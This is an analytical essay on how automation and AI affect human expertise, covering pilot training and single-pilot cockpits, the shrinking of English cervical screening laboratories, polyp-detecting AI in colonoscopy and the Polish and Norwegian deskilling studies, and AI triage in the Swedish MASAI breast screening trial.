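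People often cite the crash of Air France flight 447 as a case of deskilling. But French accident investigators found in 2012 that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. This finding suggests the crew's failure was at least partly never-skilling, because regular practice cannot preserve skills that pilots were never taught. Automation can also confuse a crew when the equipment is working. Slides from NASA give the example of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after its pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

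Regulators have since changed what pilots practise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable, much as Bainbridge had proposed for plant operators. Since 2019, US airlines have had to include recovery from a full stall and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed in their regular simulator training. European airline pilots have a proficiency check every six months. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) add in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that the European regulator increasingly favours training that builds general competencies and draws on operational evidence. Such training may prepare pilots for unfamiliar failures better than a fixed set of exercises would.

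### Safer flights and the second pilot

Supporters of reallocation can reply that flying has become much safer even as pilots' skills have declined. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding had fallen nearly fortyfold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. If automation produced even a modest part of that improvement, it has saved far more lives than were lost in crashes like Air France 447.

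This is a good reason to accept somewhat rusty pilots but not to stop training them, because airlines achieved the improvement with two trained pilots in the cockpit and regular checks on both. Better engines, weather radar and collision warnings also helped, and several of these assist pilots without taking over their work.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules require two pilots on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, safety equal to that of having two pilots at the controls "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

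Rutten and colleagues, who assessed the risks for EASA, found no adequate substitute for a second pilot checking the first. In one simulator scenario, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the resting colleague returned. In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had fallen ill. The available sensors were slower and less accurate. Waking the sleeping pilot is not a quick remedy, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

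The pilots' federation IFALPA, whose members' jobs are at stake, agrees with the conclusion and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot. EASA's finding is narrower. The researchers could not judge how well some of the systems that would support a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. They also did not show that flying with a lone pilot is as safe as flying with two, but that is different from showing that it is more dangerous.

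The research found little fault with lone pilots' hand-flying, so EASA's main reasons for keeping the second pilot would hold even if automation had never weakened pilots' skills. EASA wants evidence that new cockpit technology helps in ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot. Hospitals could likewise run diagnostic AI alongside clinicians until it has a long enough record.

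### Fewer slides and fewer laboratories

Cervical screening looks for changes that could turn into cancer. In England, trained screeners used to examine cells from every sample under a microscope. According to Public Health England's *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories* (2016), 59 laboratories handled 3.2 million samples in 2014–15. Since December 2019, the whole country has used an automated test for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection behind nearly all cervical cancers, and laboratories prepare a slide only if the test is positive. The test is not AI, but it does what many people hope AI will do, which is to clear the large, easy majority of cases and leave the rest to experts.

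NHS Digital's *Appendix J* reports that pilot projects had suggested the change would cut the need for slide reading by 80–85%. The programme merged 45 laboratories into eight during the financial year 2019–20. Figures from the British Association for Cytopathology's *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* match the pilots' forecast. All 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales replied. They had received 3,844,988 samples and read 548,224 slides, or about 14%. Northern Ireland had not yet switched.

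The HPV test misses less disease than slide reading, and *HPV Primary Screening update*, from the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, expected it to prevent around 600 more cancers a year. The update also says that laboratories were to serve larger populations in order to maintain quality. The mergers kept the number of slides per laboratory roughly the same. The old laboratories averaged about 54,000 samples each in 2014–15, all of which needed reading. England now produces about 479,000 slides a year, or about 60,000 for each of the eight laboratories.

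Screeners could see that HPV testing would eliminate most of their jobs, and laboratories struggled to keep or replace them while every sample still needed reading. Women waited longer for their results from 2016–17 onwards, years before the new test was in use everywhere, and NHS Digital describes the effect on waiting times as severe. The programme eventually had to bring in HPV testing early at some laboratories to free up slide readers for others. A hospital that announces an AI replacement for its radiologists could likewise lose them before the software is ready.

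Some of the freed effort went to other patients, as it should on the reallocation view. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Calling all cytology screeners* invited surplus staff to retrain as mammographers, because breast screening was desperately short of them. By 2024, however, cervical laboratories were short of staff too.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the remaining screeners read slides better or worse than their predecessors. The July 2025 edition of the national guidance *Cervical screening* sets them targets of detecting more than 95% of high-grade abnormalities and more than 90% of all abnormalities. Laboratories measure performance against what a second, quicker look at the slides finds, so an abnormality that both readers overlook does not count as a miss.

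Saeed-Chesterman (2025), writing for the Royal College of Pathologists, worries that expertise in serious abnormalities may decline, mainly because vaccination has made them rarer, which reorganising laboratories cannot change. HPV testing may instead help maintain expertise, because it removes mostly normal samples and leaves a larger share of abnormal ones. The guidance notes that people checking slides are more likely to miss an abnormality when they know that colleagues have already removed most of the abnormal slides. By the same logic, screeners may be more alert when they expect to find something.

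### How many experts a caseload can support

An expert needs a certain number of cases a year to stay competent. Dividing the total caseload by that number gives the maximum number of experts who can stay competent. English cervical screening is unusual in having an official minimum. Each screener must read at least 1,500 slides a year, however few hours they work, and the guidance uses this calculation to cap the number of screeners in a laboratory.

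The minimum used to be twice as high. Nuttall (2022), in *Considerations to inform minimum slide numbers to maintain cytology triage screening competencies*, gives it as 3,000 slides and proposes changing it because screening work was about to fall by 85–90%. A smaller caseload is a practical reason to lower the minimum, but it does not show that people need less practice, so the calculation should use both figures. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which AI takes over four-fifths of the slides that people still read.

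| Slides that people read | Slides a year | Most screeners at 3,000 each | Most screeners at 1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample | 3,844,988 | 1,281 | 2,563 |
| HPV-positive samples only | 548,224 | 182 | 365 |
| A fifth of HPV-positive samples | 109,645 | 36 | 73 |

The 2024 survey counted roughly 150 to 165 people whose main job was the first reading of slides. That works out at about 3,300 to 3,700 slides each, or slightly fewer because some senior staff also did first readings. Even after losing 86% of the work, the average screener read more than enough slides to meet the old minimum, and Britain had too few screeners for the slides that remained.

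AI could change that. Under the guidance's traditional formula, a full-time screener reads five slides an hour for five hours a day, or 5,500 a year. About 20 people could then read the 109,645 slides in the table's last row, although there are enough slides for 73 people to stay in practice by reading 1,500 each. Employers would have little reason to pay for the other 53. With 20 people spread over 11 laboratories, a few retirements could leave some laboratories with no screeners.

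AI may also take over part of the reading without reducing the number of slides. IBMS describes a modelling study of an AI system that would cut the average time for reviewing and reporting a slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0, saving about 71,000 staff hours a year in England. A screener could then easily meet the minimum of 1,500 slides without practising the slow search across a whole slide, so counting slides would not reveal the loss of that skill.

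The total number of slides a screener reads is also a poor guide to their experience with rare conditions. If an abnormality appears on one slide in a thousand, a screener who reads 1,500 slides a year will see it once or twice, and one who reads 3,500 will see it three or four times. Laboratories can give screeners more practice by collecting such slides from across the country and using them for teaching and tests. Everyone who reports cervical slides in England must already take part in an external scheme that tests their interpretation.

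Senior staff have lower minimums. Biomedical scientists with an advanced diploma in cervical cytology must report or review at least 750 slides a year, and Saeed-Chesterman gives a minimum of 150 cases for pathologists. This makes some sense, because senior staff see the slides that others have found difficult. But the numbers also show little agreement on how much practice an expert needs, and none of the figures comes with evidence of the workload below which accuracy starts to fall.

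### Where new experts come from

In a review of deskilling in medicine, Heudel, Crochet and Filori call the change in British cytology "structural deskilling", because the loss of cases and laboratories reduced the capacity for training. The workforce survey suggests that this is a greater problem among senior staff than junior staff. In the two main grades that read slides first, laboratories expected about 29 people to retire within five years and had at least 47 trainees in post or planned. The trainees would more than replace the people retiring, if they stay.

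Consultants give the final report on abnormal slides. Laboratories had 87 consultants, needed 16 more and expected about 30 to retire within five years. Only 11 people were training, or due to start soon, for the diploma that biomedical scientists take on the way to this work. Some new pathologists will come by another route, but four laboratories said they lacked the capacity to train junior doctors. One laboratory commented that there was no longer a pool of senior staff to recruit from. The British Association for Cytopathology ran the survey partly to support the case for digital cytology, and one respondent commented that the service needed AI to keep going.

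A consultant takes many years to train and usually begins by reading ordinary slides. If a machine reads these instead, a shortage of consultants may not appear until the people who learned on them retire. The HPV test left plenty of ordinary slides for beginners, because many positive samples contain only normal cells. An AI that cleared those samples would leave trainees with mostly difficult cases and few chances to learn how varied normal cells can look.

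Medical students may likewise get less practice at diagnosis. Cottingham (2026) reports three ways in which Nan Liu and colleagues think never-skilling could happen. Students may never develop their reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust it and when to check. They may also stop monitoring their own thinking, and so fail to notice when they are unsure. Monnerat points out in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct evidence of cause and effect in clinical trainees is still lacking.

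Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter recommended in *JAMA* in October 2026 that students train both with and without AI and learn to check its suggestions, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news summary. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much unaided work is enough, and no medical school has an equivalent of the 1,500 slides.

Trials so far provide only indirect evidence. Sketchy, a company that sells training in clinical reasoning, cites a 2026 randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations nearly halved medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations brought no measurable improvement. The trial shows how easily an AI can mislead beginners, but not whether they will be worse doctors later. Finding that out would require testing them without AI after they had used it for months or years.

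Researchers have come closer to such a test outside medicine. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students with unrestricted use of an AI tool did better than students who had never had it, but did worse than them once the tool was taken away. The software engineers Lenharo describes also learned less with an AI assistant. By contrast, Appiah cites a trial in a Harvard physics course in which students learned more, and faster, from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and the students knew they would face an exam without it. A tutor bot for Turkish school pupils, however, brought no real gains.

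These results suggest that AI harms learning most when students see its answer before they have tried to find their own. A hospital could have trainees commit to a diagnosis before showing them the AI's. Trainees would still need enough patients, and someone skilled enough to tell them when both they and the AI were wrong.

### Surgeons who no longer open the abdomen

The surgeon Nabil Chehade's experience suggests that all this planning may prove unnecessary. Tanner reports that Chehade used to worry about how younger colleagues, who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and couldn't do open operations, would fix complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

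If he is right, it was reasonable to let the skill decline, because the technology could eventually handle its own failures. The same could happen with diagnostic AI. A later system might catch the errors of an earlier one, or a cheap blood test might make a difficult scan unnecessary, as HPV testing did for most cervical slides. Training every new doctor for problems that will soon disappear would then waste time that doctors could spend on patients.

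But this is one surgeon's recollection, without figures on how often patients came to harm in the meantime. Surgeons still sometimes have to switch from keyhole to open surgery, for example to control heavy bleeding. During those fifteen or twenty years, hospitals had older surgeons who could open an abdomen when a younger one could not. The hospitals were, in Bainbridge's terms, riding on the skills of the previous generation. They could not know at the time that they would need those surgeons less and less.

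Surgical complications also tend to be obvious. A surgeon who sees bleeding knows that the operation has gone wrong, and engineers can then work on a better instrument. A missed tumour may go unnoticed for years, so both the hospital and the developer may be slow to learn that something needs fixing.

### Drilling everyone or relying on a few

The choice between these two ways of keeping reserve skill depends first on how much time there is. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes and could not hand the aircraft to anyone else, so a few expert hand-flyers at the airline's headquarters could not have helped. Cervical samples can be sent to another laboratory, and the English programme aims to return results within 14 days. Concentrating the skill in eight laboratories therefore has little downside for patients, and it gives each reader far more practice than pilots get from two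 simulator sessions a year.

Diagnosis includes both kinds of work. If the AI stops working, a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy cannot send the patient to a specialist, and an emergency doctor with a collapsing patient cannot wait for one. These doctors need the skill themselves, although how much they need depends partly on how often the AI is unavailable. A biopsy slide or a routine scan can usually go to an expert elsewhere. For these cases, a regional group of specialists who work without AI every day would probably be a better reserve than a thousand doctors who do so twice a year.

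If everyone needs the skill, the drills have to be unpredictable. Appiah suggests exercises in which staff must challenge the machine. A hospital could hold sessions without AI, using old cases with known outcomes and including diseases the doctors were not expecting. Planting AI errors in real work would be riskier. Bainbridge warned against deliberately increasing the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system, and in a hospital a planted error could also reach a patient.

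A small group of experts needs a different kind of protection. Under the screening guidance, laboratories should identify staff with critical skills and plan for their absence, and each service must have at least two consultant pathologists. Maintaining a reserve through retirements and illness means paying for more experts than the daily work requires and starting to train their successors years before they leave. That uses up part of the saving that made the AI attractive, and a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to skip it because nothing will seem to go wrong for several years.

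## Colonoscopy with polyp-detecting AI

Colonoscopy is where researchers have come closest to measuring how AI affects doctors' own diagnostic skill. The doctor, called an endoscopist, guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The main purpose is to find growths on the lining, called polyps, and remove any that could become cancer, most of which are adenomas.

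The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist looks at the marked spot, decides whether it is a polyp and, if so, usually removes it. A pathologist then examines the tissue. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the endoscopist moves the camera.

Hospitals usually judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the measure is crude, because a colonoscopy that finds one of three adenomas counts the same as one that finds all three.

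### Detection with AI

In randomised trials, endoscopists usually find adenomas in more patients when they use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an early trial of 685 patients in which the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

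Results from ordinary clinics are less consistent. At Stanford, where Zhou works, endoscopists tried AI for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it. The unit stopped using the system. ReachMD describes a randomised trial of 914 patients in German private practices that also found no significant benefit. GI & Hepatology News reports the same result in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer (*AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*). So a benefit for the average patient may not extend to a small group at high risk.

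The best evidence from everyday practice comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen VA facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The net gain was 4.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about a tenth, which is roughly half the relative increase in the pooled trials.

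Endoscopists at the VA could choose whether to switch the AI on, so this result measures the effect of having it available. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, in a survey of 124 of them, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Even endoscopists who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients improved, although Dominitz had expected the weaker ones to benefit most.

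### The Polish study

These results don't show how well endoscopists work without AI once they are used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated this at four Polish centres that installed AI in late 2021. The centres were in the ACCEPT trial, which switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, when staff were still getting used to the system.

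The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true loss could be anything from slight to severe. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

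With the AI on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That rate is 2.9 percentage points higher than on their AI-free days but 3.1 points lower than before they had any AI. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The low detection rate with AI is hard to explain. If AI improves detection and the endoscopists had only become worse at working without it, the rate with AI should have been higher than 28.4%. One possibility is that the endoscopists had begun to search less carefully whether or not they were using AI, and that the AI made up for only part of this. Another is that the patients in the later period had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the endoscopists may have lost no skill. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compared different patients before and after the AI was introduced.

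### Objections to the Polish result

The two groups of patients differed in age and sex. Those examined later had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the estimated effect barely changed. The age adjustment was fairly crude, since it treated a patient of 61 like one of 85. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

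Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried endoscopists could have missed more adenomas. That is possible, but the count excludes screening procedures, which the centres had stopped doing, so their total workload may have risen much less.

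Nobody recorded how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou considers this an important gap, because inspection time strongly affects how many adenomas they find. Recording it would also have helped to test Osmani's explanation. If endoscopists had been rushing, their inspection times should have fallen both on days with AI and on days without it.

Detection rates fell most for the centres and endoscopists that had the highest rates at the start. For example, the rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as an explanation, meaning that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This may explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in the average across all four centres, because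 the researchers had not selected them for their high rates.

Many critics doubted that anyone could lose a skill so quickly. Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, told Michigan Public (2025) that three months was "a very short period" to lose a skill built up over 26 years. The endoscopists probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like, but they may have changed how they look for one. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved over less of the picture when AI was marking polyps. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps may keep waiting when the AI is off.

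Strictly speaking, this would be a lapse of attention, not deskilling. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but an endoscopist might correct a bad habit within days of being told about it, while a lost skill could take months to rebuild.

Margondai and colleagues also object that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion, and the study may just have been too small to confirm the fall in adenomas per colonoscopy. Endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, about six per hundred colonoscopies. These larger or more abnormal growths are the most likely to become cancer. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half, so the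 result is only mildly reassuring.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and was supposed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

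The trial counted a colonoscopy as successful if the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The experienced endoscopists succeeded in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after it, and none of the changes was significant. The less experienced group's success rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

The last of these figures mostly reflects which endoscopists did the colonoscopies, rather than a lasting benefit from AI. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, and all three had scored below the group's average at the start. Endoscopists who tended to find more polyps therefore did a larger share of the colonoscopies. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists, the improvement almost disappeared. They concluded that using AI had made the endoscopists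 neither better nor worse at working without it.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the later ones took place | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer, confirmed by a pathologist | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the endoscopist |
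| Success rate without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

An odds ratio below 1 in the last row means that endoscopists were less likely to find something after using AI.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Timing is probably the most important difference. The Polish endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI, so any habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps had little time to fade. The Norwegians spent months without AI in the final phase, and their results are averaged over that whole period. If they were careless in the first week and recovered by the third, the average would barely have changed. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the loss may be temporary.

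The Polish design more closely resembles a real AI outage, in which an endoscopist who used AI yesterday has to work without it today. But neither study covers the near-constant AI use that is becoming normal at the VA. The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If unaided practice protects skill, endoscopists who get less of it may lose more skill.

Unlike the Polish detection rate, the Norwegian trial's measure also leaves out everything smaller than 5 mm. AI mainly helps endoscopists find very small adenomas, and they may start to overlook these without it. Endoscopists in both countries could therefore have become worse at finding tiny adenomas while remaining just as good at finding larger polyps. One clear advantage of the Norwegian measure is that it includes sessile serrated lesions, flat, pale growths that can also turn into cancer. The Polish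 rate left them out.

The experienced Norwegians did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Several found its sound particularly irritating, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some disliked the software and paid little attention to it.

Ordinary learning makes the less experienced group's results hard to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and people who had done only a few hundred colonoscopies would normally improve in that time. AI could have slowed their learning without making their results worse than before. To detect such never-skilling, the trial would have needed a comparison group of similar endoscopists who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues make a related criticism of a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady and the best endoscopists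 kept improving.

"No deskilling found" is also weaker than it sounds. Pedersen and colleagues chose a sample size that would probably detect a five-point rise while endoscopists were using AI, but they did not design the trial to detect a small fall afterwards. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with this one, so a loss of two or three points would be consistent with both studies.

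That seems the most reasonable estimate for now, although it's also quite possible that there was no loss at all. In their reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses, not definite conclusions.

### Whether assisted performance is what counts

Appiah argues that even if the six-point loss is real, it would matter little, because the right comparison is between endoscopists who use AI and endoscopists who don't. Appiah contrasts the Polish result with a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI raised detection by roughly 20%. Higher detection means fewer missed cancers, so endoscopists who insisted on working without AI out of pride would be irresponsible.

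The pooled study is probably *Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection* by Makar, Abdelmalak and colleagues (2025), which combined 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants. However, Appiah compares a fall in percentage points with a relative gain. A fall of six points from 28.4% is a relative loss of 21%, so the loss without AI is about as large as the gain with it. Whether patients benefit then depends on how often endoscopists have AI.

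A gain of 20% would lift detection from 28.4% to 34.1%. If detection drops to 22.4% whenever the AI is missing, the reallocation view's break-even calculation shows that patients gain overall only if AI is present in more than (28.4 − 22.4)/(34.1 − 22.4), or about 51%, of procedures. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Detection with AI | Detection without AI, after using it | Share of procedures that must have AI |
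|---|---|---|
| 34.1% (gain of a fifth) | 22.4% (Polish estimate) | 51% |
| 34.1% | 26.8% (smallest loss in the Polish interval) | 22% |
| 34.1% | 17.9% (largest loss in the Polish interval) | 65% |
| 31.2% (gain of a tenth, as at the VA) | 22.4% | 68% |
| 25.3% (Polish rate with AI) | 22.4% | No share is enough |

A hospital with AI in every examination room would easily meet any of the requirements in the first four rows. The VA has bought the devices for all its facilities, and equipment faults are unlikely to affect a third of procedures. But a hospital with one device for four rooms could do harm if its endoscopists rotated among the rooms. It would do better to keep the same few endoscopists in the room with AI, or wait until it could equip them all.

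In the last row, patients are worse off even if the AI never fails, because endoscopists with AI find less than they used to find alone. The Polish centres were in this position during the study. They used AI in 53% of the later procedures, just above the first break-even point, yet endoscopists found adenomas in only 24.0% of all patients. Something other than AI, such as the change in patients, may have caused the fall. But Appiah's argument holds only if the rate with AI is higher than the rate before anyone had it, and most trials do not measure that.

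In a typical trial, the same endoscopists examine some patients with AI and others without it. If using AI has made them worse at working alone, their results in the comparison group will be poor, which makes the AI look better than it is. With the Polish figures, for example, a trial run entirely in the later period would have shown detection rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it. A 20% relative gain on the reduced rate of 22.4% would give 26.9%, still below the original 28.4%.

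Zhou replies that this idea is hard to support without checking how each trial was done, including whether the endoscopists in the comparison group had used AI before. The VA study mostly avoids this problem because it compared each facility with its own earlier results and with facilities that had received no AI, and it still found higher detection with AI. So Appiah is probably right about hospitals like the VA's, although the true gain there may be closer to 10% than 20%. The argument is weaker for experienced endoscopists like the Norwegians, who gained nothing from the AI that could offset even a small loss of skill.

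### Growths the AI does not mark

The break-even calculation also treats all adenomas alike and leaves out other growths. Makar and colleagues found that AI did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, and the VA study found no improvement either. If endoscopists search less thoroughly because they are waiting for the AI to draw a box, they could miss more of these lesions even when the AI is working perfectly, and the adenoma detection rate would not show it. Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions, which take more concentration to see, but nobody has tested this.

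Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, are more hopeful. They predict that an endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps could concentrate on moving the camera behind folds and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to calculators and autopilots. It would be an excellent use of the spared attention, because the software cannot find a polyp that is hidden from the camera. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear the opposite. Current systems do not warn endoscopists who have left part of the bowel unseen or pulled the camera back too fast, so nothing prompts them to use their attention this way.

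There is little evidence for either prediction. At the VA, endoscopists with AI took about as long over the examination as those without it. This suggests that they were not rushing, but examination time is a poor guide to where they were looking. Appiah accepts that "collaboration presupposes competence", and in colonoscopy the AI depends on the endoscopist for every picture it analyses.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off, much as airlines drill their pilots. The records would be cheap to keep, and a hospital could use them to work out its own break-even point. If the AI really helps, though, some patients examined without it will get a less thorough examination so that their doctor can practise. Doctors could avoid this by practising on old videos or simulators, but only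 for spotting polyps, not for steering the camera.

### Small adenomas and cancer deaths

All these calculations count patients with at least one adenoma, but what matters to patients is whether they get cancer or die of it. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small, and most of those would never become cancer. In the pooled analysis that Zhou cites, endoscopists using AI found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients, compared with 11.5% without it. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) covers a pooled analysis that counted growths instead of patients and found no difference in advanced ones.

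Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, discuss two randomised trials in people whose stool test had found traces of blood. These people are more likely than most to have advanced growths, so a useful detector should have a good chance of showing a benefit. In both trials, using AI increased the number of small growths endoscopists found but not the number of advanced ones. Puig and Pellisé suggest that the endoscopists were already so good that they had little room to improve.

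Finding more small adenomas leads to more follow-up colonoscopies, which use up appointments that other patients need. Makar and colleagues also found that endoscopists using AI removed harmless tissue 39% more often, although the VA saw no such increase. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy only weakly recommends AI, and the American Gastroenterological Association has declined to recommend for or against it because the evidence on cancer and deaths is so uncertain.

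*AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that, in an analysis of US health records presented in 2026, the rate of interval cancers, those that appear between one colonoscopy and the next, fell to nearly half its earlier level. The analysis covered more than three million colonoscopies, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But the researchers compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. Better endoscopes, better bowel preparation or more careful endoscopists in the later period could account for some or all of the improvement.

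Doubts about the benefit of finding small adenomas weaken both sides of the dispute. If finding an extra one makes little difference to patients, the 20% gain in the trials and the six-point loss in Poland both matter less. The loss may still matter more than the gain. Researchers linked high detection rates to fewer cancers before endoscopists had AI, when a high rate was a sign that the endoscopist searched the whole bowel carefully. AI can raise the rate without making anyone more careful. But if an endoscopist's detection rate falls when working without AI, that could mean they have become less careful in general, which could lead them to miss growths of every size.

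The ACCEPT trial should eventually show whether AI reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it. But the endoscopists who examine its comparison patients without AI use AI on other days, a weakness the Polish study exposed. If working with AI makes them worse without it, ACCEPT will overestimate how much AI helps patients. Researchers could check for this by including some centres that have never had AI, as the VA study did.

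## Breast screening with AI in place of a second reader

A Swedish breast screening trial counted cancers, including those found after a normal result, whereas colonoscopy trials have mostly counted growths that might become cancer. Other researchers have tested the retained-expertise view's assumption that experienced readers will notice when the AI is wrong.

In most European programmes, two specialists read every screening mammogram, because a single reader misses some cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A programme that screens 100,000 women therefore pays for 100,000 extra readings to find about 44 more cancers. Readers recall a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer, and two radiologists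 can settle a difficult case at a consensus meeting. In the region of Skåne, where the Swedish trial took place, the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

### How the AI chose between one reader and two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman.

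The radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they read the mammograms first without the AI's marks around suspicious areas and then with them. The riskiest 1% carried an extra warning, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the AI was obviously wrong. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to bias the radiologists, and wanted to use that bias to make them more suspicious when the score was high and to prevent needless recalls when it was low.

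The scores sorted the women very well, as the interim results for the AI group show:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

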